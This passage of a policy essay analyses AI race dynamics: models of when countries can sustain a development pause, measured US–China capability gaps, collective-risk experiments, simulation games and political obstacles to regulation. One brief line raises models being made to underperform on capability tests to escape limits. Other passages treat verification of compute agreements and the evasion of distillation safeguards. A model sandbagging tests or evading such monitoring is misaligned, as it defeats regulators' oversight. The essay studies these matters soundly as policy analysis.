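| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain from pausing runs out at month 18.9. Until then, the two countries can sustain the pause, though racing is also an equilibrium, as in an assurance game. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

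The date moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the countries can sustain the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
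| The follower expects only 45% of the control in an open race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, which reduces the temptation to cheat and raises what each country will pay for monitoring. Unlike the other figures, 31.8 is the month after which a country that cheated could no longer catch up before the scheduled end of the example's 36-month pause.

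None of these dates is close to the end of a five-year pause. In the model, only growth in computing power shortens the catch-up time, so an agreement that also stopped that growth would keep the catch-up time from shrinking. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that the same stock of idle chips could produce a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed, and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" for that reason.

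### How far to trust the dates

The window shrinks because computing power grows, but the dates depend on the values Gan gives to survival and to control over AI, which he writes are not guided by any evidence. He also assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40% if both race, while his simulation of the scenario gives 2.3% for a full 36-month pause and 80% for a race. With the simulated figures, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by restarting. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4.

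If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of the scenario's 75%, the threat is credible from the start, but a pause is worth so much less that the countries can sustain it only until month 0.1.

The example also works only if a temporary lead is decisive. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits all 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader, but the leader then restarts with more computing power and still finishes the takeoff first, in month 39.6. A government that cared only about finishing first would therefore have little to fear from such a breach.

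Deterrence is also weaker than it sounds. Even with the most monitoring both countries would pay for, a follower that cheated at the start of the pause would have a 51% chance of going undetected until it caught up. The example works because each government compares average payoffs. A government that found defeat intolerable would want much better odds of catching a cheater, and getting them would cost more than the whole gain from cooperating. Like the timing models, Gan's model leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn.

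### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same takeoff model to companies. In the model, three companies each put half of their computing power into capability research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that set the same research share for all three to maximize their joint payoff would cut that share to 0.06%. The takeoff would then last 69 months, with a 6% risk of catastrophe.

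The difference comes from what each company counts. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazard added up over the takeoff) by 0.0025, the monthly discount rate. A racing company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it needs a reduction three times as large, or 0.0075. Delay would also set it back in the contest for commercial leadership, which raises the required reduction by another 0.075. The total is 0.0825, 33 times what the common rule requires.

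The 18 months are an assumption, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would develop at exactly that speed. Only the 69 months are a result of the model.

One company's restraint reduces the risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule. If it alone cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, would still leave the risk at 54%, because the racing companies would put all the rest into capability research. Gan therefore expects the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which sets no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before.

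If every company immediately publishes all its capability findings, the companies slow down even without a speed limit. No company can get ahead, so speed wins no customers. Each company's research also advances everyone's technology, so a company that speeds up bears the full increase in danger through its own products and can no longer disregard two thirds of it as falling on others. In the model, these two effects slow the companies to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish with delays and keep some work private, which restores part of the reward for speed. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of this model.

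The result weakens or does not hold under several other assumptions. If the takeoff at full speed takes less than about 13 months, or the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes companies choose the assumed 50% research share. If safety research taught nothing, a slower takeoff would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow development. At a full-speed risk of 25%, a common rule still lowers the risk to 3.8%, but a racing company requires about seven times as much benefit from a month's delay as the rule does, instead of 33 times.

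A foreign rival also makes the 69 months unattainable. In Gan's two-country model, a leader whose companies all cut their research share to 0.06% loses its lead after about 13.6 months. With a rival, the safest constant share is 2.5% if safety spending stays the same, and the risk of catastrophe from either country is then 57%.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also by Gan, examines how much safety a regulator can promise if it can delay development by at most a year. The final model in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as a monthly risk limit allows. At the productivity Gan assumes for safety research, bringing the model under the limit would take all of a company's computing power for 17.2 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so with a year's delay it can last at most 30. The regulator can therefore meet both the risk limit and the deadline only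 if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed. If the delay could be at most six months, that minimum would rise to 72%.

The company can come close to this minimum by spending its extra time on safety first, while its stock of chips grows. Because computing power quadruples in a year, it can then repeat the full-speed development path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for more safety work. This plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services. It works only if early safety research still protects people from much later models.

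### How the inputs compare with measurements

All three papers are working papers by one author. He used AI software to derive the algebra and write the simulations, and says he checked the output himself. The papers' central inputs come from the AI Futures Project: the 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk, the 40% risk under strict regulation, the lead of four to eight months, and the one year China would need to catch up. The Project offered the takeoff length and the risks "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of making AI safe.

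The American lead is the easiest of these inputs to check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Kyle Chan put the gap at "several months or more" in testimony to the US House committee on China in April 2026. Epoch AI measures the gap by public release dates, and ChinaTalk thinks this understates the lead by about two months, because American companies use their best models internally before releasing them.

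Estimates of the lead also change with each large release. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* predicted in 2025 that China would probably match American models that year, but Epoch AI's estimate of the gap has never been below four months. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* reports that by mid-2026 the United States seemed to be pulling further ahead, until the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Moonshot says the model is comparable to the best American ones, but a joint assessment by the American and British governments, reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

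Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, and was probably the best one available when it was released. So in mid-2026 open-weight models were about as far behind the frontier as China was. That estimate is based on one model's performance in one field. A model six months behind at breaking into computers could be further behind at AI research, which matters more for a takeoff.

These figures all measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap and distinguishes it from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Gan's response window is a forward-looking gap, and it can only be forecast, because no leading country has ever stopped, which would have let someone measure how long its rival took to catch up.

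The nearest thing to evidence about it is an estimate by IFP, a think tank, which ChinaTalk uses for its own figure of 13 to 14 months. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have risen with computing power, IFP calculates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) cuts that lead by 6.5 months. ChinaTalk suspects that other advantages of following cut it a little more, since a developer that waits a few months can buy the same training data much more cheaply.

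Under this estimate, as in Gan's model, much of China's progress comes from following the leader, but China's own research is faster than Gan assumes. In his model, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, as if it had about a sixtieth of the leader's computing power. At the measured ratio of a sixteenth, the square-root rule would give 25%. This is close to one of Gan's variants, in which own research runs at 27% and diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's progress. In that variant, the response window starts at 9.1 months, and the countries can sustain the pause only until month 8.0. His main result therefore looks too optimistic by nearly a year.

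Some evidence suggests there is more time to act. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data taken by distillers by 90% to 99%, according to ChinaTalk, though the company expects attackers to find ways around them. A model's hidden reasoning is easier to protect than the code it writes and the actions it takes on a customer's computer. Chan also told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services and are not aiming for AGI. If he is right, the government may support its developers' own research less than a country racing to build AGI would, which would leave more time to act.

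How fast the time to act runs out depends on how fast computing power grows. Gan's doubling time of six months matches a 2022 estimate by Sevilla and colleagues for the computing power used to train models since the early 2010s. But his model depends on all the chips a country owns, which is a different quantity from the computing power used in training. Export controls could slow the growth of China's chip stock, and a larger domestic chip industry could speed it up.

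### Whether a leader that slows down alone loses its lead

Treasury Secretary Bessent said China was "trailing substantially" in AI, in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). If he is right, the United States has some room to slow down. Anthropic describes the lead as less secure. It expects the United States to have a commanding lead by 2028 if the government tightens chip controls and stops distillation, and near-parity with China if it does neither. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in both measures.

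The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could slow down on its own for up to about a year and speed up again if China came close. It adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a state. If they raced to superhuman AI, China might therefore get the same systems almost immediately, while a slower pace would give them time to improve their security. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens China's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

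A slowdown also delays a developer less than one might expect, because each advance takes several times as much computing power as the last. In Gan's model, a developer that cuts its research share from 50% to 25% finishes the takeoff after 22.1 months instead of 18. Holding back releases may reduce the lead even less. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies tested each model for six more months before releasing it, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change.

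How the leader slows down matters as much as for how long. The AI Futures Project would prefer a slowdown late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest and AI can help most with safety research, so it favours a monthly limit on risk over a fixed limit on research. Gan finds that the fixed limit on research does better when a follower is racing. The table gives the chance that either country causes a catastrophe.

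| What the leader does while the follower races | If the danger ends when the first country finishes | If both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Puts 5% of its computing power into research and 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |
| Keeps to a monthly risk limit | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for its own AI research | 87% | 97% |

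The risk limit lowers the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% when no rival is counted. But it slows the leader just when both countries have highly capable systems, so the follower catches up and its less careful project adds to the risk. A fixed limit on research instead spreads the delay over the whole takeoff.

The first column assumes that whoever finishes first also ends the danger from the other country, for example by defending against its AI. The last column drops that assumption. A pause by the leader alone then does little, because the follower still builds the same dangerous system. Even a two-year joint pause leaves a 79% risk, compared with 7% in the first column.

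The usual objection, that a country which slows down loses, overstates the risk of a reversible slowdown of several months by the leader. By every estimate here, the United States has some time, and its measured lead supports that. The objection is sound for an open-ended slowdown, since even advocates of a unilateral slowdown don't claim that the United States has much more than a year. A government that postpones a modest domestic law until China agrees to one is giving up time it could probably use without falling behind.

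### What a later law cannot undo

An effective limit on an open-weight model, one whose parameters (weights) are published, has to be in place by the day of its release, regardless of any estimate of the race. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it by switching it off. Once the weights are published, a later law can punish people for using or sharing them but can't recover the copies.

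A dangerous ability that first appears in a private American model could be free to download about six months later. A legislature that waited for proof of harm would have to find the proof and pass a law within that time, and an American law would not bind a company like Moonshot. Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests keeping weights inside secure data centres and monitoring the data centres. A government loses control only of models that are already out. It can still control the next model, and it can make large-scale use of the old ones harder by restricting chips.

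A threshold set in computing power becomes outdated more gradually, as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, the lower of the two rates of improvement that Barnett cites, a regulator would have to cut the threshold by two thirds every year to keep covering the same abilities. Each cut would cover more companies and universities, many of them doing harmless work.

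Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres. A country that wanted to cheat would have a reason to spread out its training this way. A threshold for the main training run also misses abilities that come from work done after that run, or from giving a finished model more computing power when it answers.

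Better methods could also shorten the response window. If a secret programme's computing power quadrupled every year, and better methods also cut the computing power it needed to a third each year, its effective computing power would double every 3.3 months. That is close to Gan's fast case, in which the countries can sustain the pause only until month 10.9. A pause in capability research should slow these savings but probably not stop them. The AI Futures Project expects people to keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models even during a full pause.

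If limits instead depended on tests of what models can do, companies would have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect that.

Better verification would slow the loss of control, but it takes time to build. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if governments let them in. Another promising method is to limit the data connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can run models for users but can't be used for a large training run. Secure processors that record what each chip does could probably be ready to fit to existing chips in less than two years, but most of the other methods need years of research. If governments began that work only at the start of an 18-month takeoff, much of the equipment would arrive after the takeoff ended.

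## Experiments with people, simulated officials and AI agents

A government that waits for better evidence, or for its rivals to move, assumes that it can still act with the others when time runs short. Experiments with real money have measured how often small groups act together in time when everyone can see the deadline.

### Saving together to avoid a loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) gave the members of six-person groups €40 each and ten rounds to collect €120 in a common fund. In each round, every member paid in €0, €2 or €4 after seeing what the others had paid in the previous round. If the group reached the target, its members kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group.

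An equal share of the target was €20, or €2 a round. The table compares what each member could expect if everyone paid that share and if nobody paid anything.

| Chance of losing everything | All pay their share | Nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 | None |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | Hardly any |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | About half |

The failures at a 10% risk are easy to understand, because members did better by keeping their money and taking the risk. At 50%, contributing had no advantage on average. At 90%, contributing was worth five times as much as doing nothing, yet only about half of the groups succeeded, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*.

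Most groups narrowly missed the target, which *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* describes as the worst possible result. A group that stopped at €118 had paid nearly the full amount and still faced the full risk. At a 90% risk, each member could expect to keep about €2, half as much as if nobody had paid. Groups usually fell short because they coordinated poorly in the final rounds.

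Waiting doesn't raise the total cost in this game, but it leaves no room for anyone to make a mistake or refuse. If the fund is empty after five rounds, the six members can still reach €120, but only if all of them pay €4 in every remaining round. If one member pays €2 even once, the group fails. A group whose members each paid €2 in all of the first five rounds needs another €60, which any three of them could supply.

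With several rounds, a member can also pay €2 and stop if the others pay nothing, instead of risking €20 at once. Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013) studied this with an evolutionary model in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*. When the risk of catastrophe is low, paying nothing is the only equilibrium. High risk favours equilibria in which the group pays enough. At intermediate risk, a group's chances depend heavily on whether its members can contribute over several rounds, which helps large groups most. Small early steps are therefore useful partly because they let others respond, which rivals cannot do while a government waits to make one large commitment.

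The experiment tested whether people would share a cost, and restraint in an AI race is harder in two ways. First, five members could make up for a sixth who paid nothing by paying €24 each in total, but four careful developers cannot make up for a fifth that races when the danger comes from the most advanced system. Second, a developer that pauses falls behind its competitors, which didn't happen to members who paid. On the other hand, governments can negotiate and sign treaties, and they have far more than €40 to lose.

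### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's groups knew exactly how much they had to save, whereas nobody knows which ability would make an AI system uncontrollable. A second set of experiments suggests that this kind of ignorance is especially harmful to cooperation.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the reason. Suppose ten countries can each pay for precautions at a cost of 1 per unit, and every country loses 20 if the total falls short of a threshold. If the threshold is known to be 100, the countries are in an assurance game. When the other nine have paid 10 each, the tenth should also pay 10, because that saves it 20. When the others pay nothing, it should pay nothing either, since it would have to pay 100 alone to avoid the loss.

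Uncertainty about the threshold turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 150, another unit of precautions reduces the chance of catastrophe by at most one percentage point. That reduction is worth 0.2 to the country that contributes the unit, so contributing nothing is its dominant strategy. Yet the same unit is worth 2 to the ten countries together, and if each contributed 15, they would all be safe and each would give up less than it would lose in a catastrophe.

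The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this reasoning in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). When groups knew the threshold, they were almost certain to avoid the catastrophe. Uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do made little difference, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay caused cooperation to collapse. Barrett had explained why a known threshold helps in a theoretical paper on climate treaties. He wrote that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe" when the threshold is clear and crossing it would do enough damage.

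Countries can still cooperate when the uncertainty is smaller. In the example, a country gains by paying for another unit as long as the range of possible thresholds is less than 20 wide, such as 95 to 105. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derived a "dividing line" of this kind and ran experiments on both sides of it. Behaviour changed sharply around the line, as they had predicted.

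If these results carry over to AI, more agreement about how bad a catastrophe would be may do little to help bring about an international limit. Evidence about where the danger begins would help more, but it would have to be quite precise. A vague warning still has some value, since *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate better with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold. Groups facing an uncertain threshold also coped better when their members shared the burden evenly and showed early on that they were willing to contribute.

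Governments could try to replace the unknown danger line with an agreed one, such as a limit on computing power or on what a model can do in tests. This solves only part of the problem, because an agreed line needs monitoring that a natural threshold does not. In the experiments, crossing the threshold automatically brought a large loss, but a country that crosses an agreed line loses something only if inspectors notice and other countries respond.

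### Two people in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people were paid to play a race similar to the one in Han and colleagues' evolutionary model. Participants were recruited online, and the analysis covers the choices of 338 of them. Each played a company competing with one run by another participant. In every round, both chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately.

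The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The leader at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it. The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The results supported neither of the two predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. Participants were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and those who had chosen riskier gambles beforehand did not choose Unsafe more often.

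The difference between 10% and the higher levels is also uncertain. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. When the researchers adjusted for nationality, age and other characteristics, the differences between risk levels were no longer statistically significant.

The scoring helps to explain why the maximum mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe round was enough to win the whole prize. Some real markets work similarly, with all customers moving to a slightly better product. Even at the 90% maximum, one Unsafe round carried only a 10% chance of a setback, so it was worth about £2 on average, compared with £1.18 for staying Safe and sharing the prize.

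Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that people tended to match their rival. For a participant who had just chosen Safe in a fairly even race, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. But part of this may arise because some pairs took more risks than others throughout. In a model that accounted for each pair's general level of risk-taking, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard.

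The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind made people more likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both had chosen Safe, but this result was significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Among people who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and those in the lead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

The experiment gives some support to the assurance game's prediction that unsafe conduct spreads from one competitor to the other. It doesn't show whether people would stop a race, because participants couldn't stop, propose a deal or punish a cheat. The setback also hit only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe might harm everyone. And a person playing alone for a bonus of at most £5 has no investors, voters or safety staff to answer to.

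### Playing governments and companies

Simulation games lack the controlled comparisons of laboratory experiments, but they let players negotiate, spy and change their plans. Between September 2020 and July 2024, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build extremely powerful AI. They describe the sessions in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. In each turn, which represents about two years, a team can take two policy actions and decides how to spend its research capacity. It can keep either secret.

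Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. Think tanks, university courses, training programmes and student groups booked most of the sessions, and AI companies booked four. In at least 10 sessions, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. The players were therefore much better informed about AI risks than the public, and many were already worried about those risks.

The companies usually raced each other. Their teams spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but often gave it a low priority in their own research. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few sessions, and at least one team usually broke the agreement. In quite a few sessions, the losing side attacked the leading side to stop it from finishing.

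The government teams tended to act late. Some were still working on misinformation and data protection when companies were about to automate large numbers of jobs or build the most advanced systems in the game. Sometimes a government did take strong measures on AI safety in the first turns, but then dropped the subject to pursue other goals. A government that passes an early rule may therefore have to keep strengthening it.

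In almost every session, the facilitator offered the team that had built the most advanced AI a chance to delay its deployment for safety reasons, and no team accepted. Some teams agreed to pause earlier, before anyone had such a system, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say these sessions often ended better. If real developers behave the same way, a limit has to come before a company has a system ready to release.

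But the game may exaggerate the pressure to deploy. Players know when the session is about to end, so a team that holds back on the final turn may not get another chance to win, and it has no later turns in which to benefit from a reputation for restraint. A real company expects to be in business next year, though it might feel similar pressure if it believed that the first deployment would decide the race.

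The facilitators' assumptions also affect the outcomes. They designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments regulate or plan in advance, and they made AI progress faster than they themselves expected. A government limited to two actions every two years will struggle to keep up. When teams reached a treaty, the facilitator sometimes secretly asked each one whether it wanted to comply or defect, which may have encouraged cheating. The facilitators' view that early pauses end better depends partly on their own rules for deciding whether a system is safe.

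There is also no exact count of races, agreements or breaches. Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied largely on the memories of three facilitators, who had also designed the game, and had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. None of the sessions took place in China. Players representing the Chinese government often treated safety as a priority, but this only shows how mostly Western players imagine that government would act.

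The game is more useful for finding ways a plan could fail than for estimating how often it would. For example, a player can discover that a treaty leaves the losing side afraid for its independence, and that this fear leads to an attack. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that an agreement would have to guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and authoritarian states.

### Language models as regulators

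Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, replaced human players with language models. One copy of a model played a developer who chose whether to comply with safety rules, another played a regulator who chose whether to enforce them, and a third played a user who chose whether to adopt the developer's AI. The researchers ran one-round and ten-round games separately with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

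The payoffs give a regulator a reason to wait, because one that gains mainly from catching offenders has little reason to prevent the offence. Suppose that users adopt AI whatever the regulator does. Compliance costs the developer 0.5, and an enforcing regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5, so the developer should comply only if it expects enforcement. At the low cost of regulation, enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, so it would rather be lenient towards a safe developer. When the reward for catching an unsafe developer is more than 1, the regulator would rather enforce the rules once there is a breach.

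The payoffs change if users adopt AI only when the regulator has a reputation for enforcement. A lenient regulator then gets nothing, because nobody uses the product. If the regulator enforces the rules and the developer complies, each gets 3.5. But there is also an equilibrium in which users stay away, the developer ignores the rules and the regulator doesn't enforce them. Everyone gets nothing, and neither the developer nor the regulator can gain by changing its choice alone.

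In the single-round game with conditional trust, the GPT-4o agents mostly chose adoption, compliance and enforcement, while the Mistral agents moved towards distrust, unsafe development and leniency. Both models faced the same payoffs, so the difference came from the models themselves. Over ten rounds without conditional trust, the GPT-4o agents playing developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so. The Mistral agents in those roles became less cooperative at first but recovered after a few rounds.

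The models behaved more alike when Buscemi and colleagues assigned them personalities, such as an aggressive or cooperative developer and a lenient or strict regulator. With conditional trust and a low cost of regulation, most of these versions of the game ended in distrust, unsafe development and lenient regulation. The same often happened even with GPT-4o, which had mostly cooperated under the same payoffs without assigned personalities.

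Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the agents combine the payoffs with what they have absorbed from text about real companies and regulators. If they are right, an agent that plays a lenient regulator may be repeating a common opinion about regulators, and more runs would only repeat that opinion. Human participants also bring opinions to an experiment, but they have their own money at stake, while a language model has nothing to gain or lose.

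The game also leaves out the competition that makes governments postpone rules. It has one developer and one regulator, so no company can move abroad and no foreign rival can overtake the developer. Leniency in the game means not enforcing an existing rule, rather than postponing a new one. The game's results are therefore weak evidence about what a ministry would do. They are more relevant to a ministry that asks a language model for advice on regulation, because two models given the same facts might recommend opposite policies.

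## How postponed rules become harder to pass: political models and three earlier technologies

In those experiments, the payoffs stayed the same however long the players waited. But a government that postpones a rule may find it harder to pass later, because the companies the rule would restrict have grown or because more people depend on their products. Economists and lawyers have described four ways a postponement can last or make the next vote harder, which can be roughly tested against the history of three earlier technologies.

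### Holding out so that someone else pays

Alesina and Drazen (1989), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, asked why countries let large deficits and high inflation continue when everyone knows they have to end. Their answer is a war of attrition between two interest groups. Ending the deficit requires higher taxes, and the group that gives in first permanently pays the larger share of them. Until one group gives in, the government covers part of the deficit through inflation or other damaging taxes and borrows the rest. Each group knows its own losses from this but not the other's, so each holds out, hoping the other will give in first.

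Like the two shops fighting over a market, each group weighs what it loses by waiting against the chance that the other gives in first. The model gives the average waits below if the interest rate is 5%, damaging taxes cover half of the deficit, and each unit of those taxes does a group extra harm of between 0.5 and 1.5, with every value equally likely.

| Share of the new taxes paid by the group that gives in | Average wait |
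|---|---|
| 50% | None |
| 60% | 4 years |
| 75% | 12 years |
| 90% | 24 years |

After 12 years, the taxes needed to stop the debt from growing are 35% higher than at the start. The delay is due entirely to the unequal split, because two groups that had to pay equal shares would settle at once. Alesina and Drazen also find that anything that makes waiting more bearable, such as linking wages to prices during inflation, prolongs the delay.

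When one side finally gives in, it often accepts terms it had rejected before. The programme that ended France's inflation in 1926 closely resembled one that had failed in 1924, and Israel's successful plan of July 1985 contained many measures its government had earlier turned down. Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi tested the theory on a large sample of countries in *Who Adjusts and When?* (2006) and found that governments were more likely to end a deficit or an inflation during a crisis, just after taking office, or when they had a large majority and few constraints on the executive.

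In this model, waiting makes the reform more expensive but not impossible. Alesina and Drazen say the same can happen with any policy that has large effects on who pays. Evidence of this in AI would be that all the main parties agreed they needed a rule, disputed who should bear it (large developers or small ones, those who build models or those who use them), and eventually agreed on terms that one side had refused. The model doesn't cover a party that rejects the rule altogether.

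The model also applies only if waiting hurts the groups that are holding out. If the harm from unregulated AI falls mostly on people who have no part in the negotiations, neither side has a reason to give in, and the stalemate can last until a disaster or an election breaks it.

### Voters who cannot tell whether they would gain

Voters can also reject a reform that would benefit most of them. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show this with an example of 100 voters. A reform helps one industry, where 40 of them work, and harms another, where 60 work. The 40 gain 0.2 each. Of the 60, 20 will move to the growing industry and also gain 0.2 each, while the other 40 lose 0.2 each. If all the voters knew in advance whether they would gain or lose, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40.

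But suppose none of the 60 knows who will be able to move. Each then has a one in three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two in three chance of losing 0.2, for an average loss of about 0.067. So all 60 vote against the reform, even though they know most voters would end up better off.

The same ignorance can lead voters to accept a reform that most of them will regret. They can repeal it once they see how they have fared, whereas voters who reject a reform don't learn how they would have fared, so they reject it again. Fernandez and Rodrik point to Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments liberalised trade against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's staunchest defender. A 2004 comment on their paper, also called *Resistance to Reform*, argues that an adopted reform may last longer than their model implies, because people move into the work it rewards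 and then vote to keep it.

This mechanism keeps an obstacle in place without making it larger. It also weakens the case for waiting to learn more, because a legislature can learn some of what it wants to know, such as which firms a rule would hurt, only after the rule takes effect somewhere.

An example in AI would be a rule that most people opposed before it passed and most supported a few years later. Such a reversal is plausible for a rule with visible effects, such as a right to have a person review an automated decision. It is less plausible for a limit meant to prevent a catastrophe, because the companies it restricts would know what they had lost, but nobody could tell whose lives it had saved, even if it worked.

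### An industry that grows while the rule waits

Fernandez and Rodrik offered their theory as an alternative to the one the economist Mancur Olson set out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a few companies gain from the absence of a rule and millions of people each lose a little, only the companies organise. Each member of the public would benefit from a campaign whether or not they helped to pay for it, so few help.

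The imbalance can grow while a rule is postponed. Suppose a rule would cost an industry 2% of its revenue and save 200 million people $25 a year each, or $5 billion in total. When the industry earns $10 billion a year, defeating the rule is worth $200 million a year to it. When it earns $200 billion, defeating the same rule is worth $4 billion. The public would still gain more than the industry would lose, but hardly anyone will give up a day's work to fight for $25. In their setting, Alesina and Drazen similarly expect each side to spend more on lobbying as growing debt raises the stakes.

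Growth can also create opposition to an industry. A larger industry has more customers to disappoint, competes with more businesses, and gets more attention from journalists and voters. It may also split if its largest companies can afford to comply with a rule and their smaller rivals can't. So rising revenue, or even rising spending on lobbyists, would not be enough to show this mechanism in AI. We would need evidence that legislators defeated a bill because of the industry's campaign, and that an equally strict bill could have passed when the industry was smaller. That is hard to establish, since the technology and the public's view of it change over the same years.

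### Growing too big to ban

In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry (2017) use that term for businesses that make changing the law a significant part of their plans, such as Uber, Airbnb, Tesla and the fantasy sports site DraftKings. Their summary for a University of Oxford (2017) law blog describes three techniques. A company operates in a legal grey area, or breaks the law, and asks forgiveness later. It tries to become "too big to ban" before regulators act. It also asks its users to put pressure on politicians, as DraftKings and its competitor FanDuel did to win laws that let them operate.

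Having many users protects these companies differently from the revenue in Olson's argument. A city that bans a taxi app in its first month annoys a few hundred people. If it waits until half the city uses the app, the ban takes something away from half the voters. They notice immediately, and the company can message them on their phones, so it doesn't need to outspend anyone. Pollman and Barry think the method works best for businesses that are well funded, can expand fast and have close contact with their customers. The companies that offer popular chatbots meet all three conditions.

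If this happened in AI, a product would launch where the law was unclear, grow quickly and prompt a campaign among its users, and legislators would justify an exemption by the number of users. But this mechanism protects products that people already have. A limit on training a more powerful model takes nothing away from users of the current one, so a developer would have to persuade them to defend something they had never tried. Users are therefore a stronger obstacle to withdrawing a model than to stopping the next one. This difference would shrink if businesses came to plan around regular improvements.

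### The hydrogen bomb test of 1952

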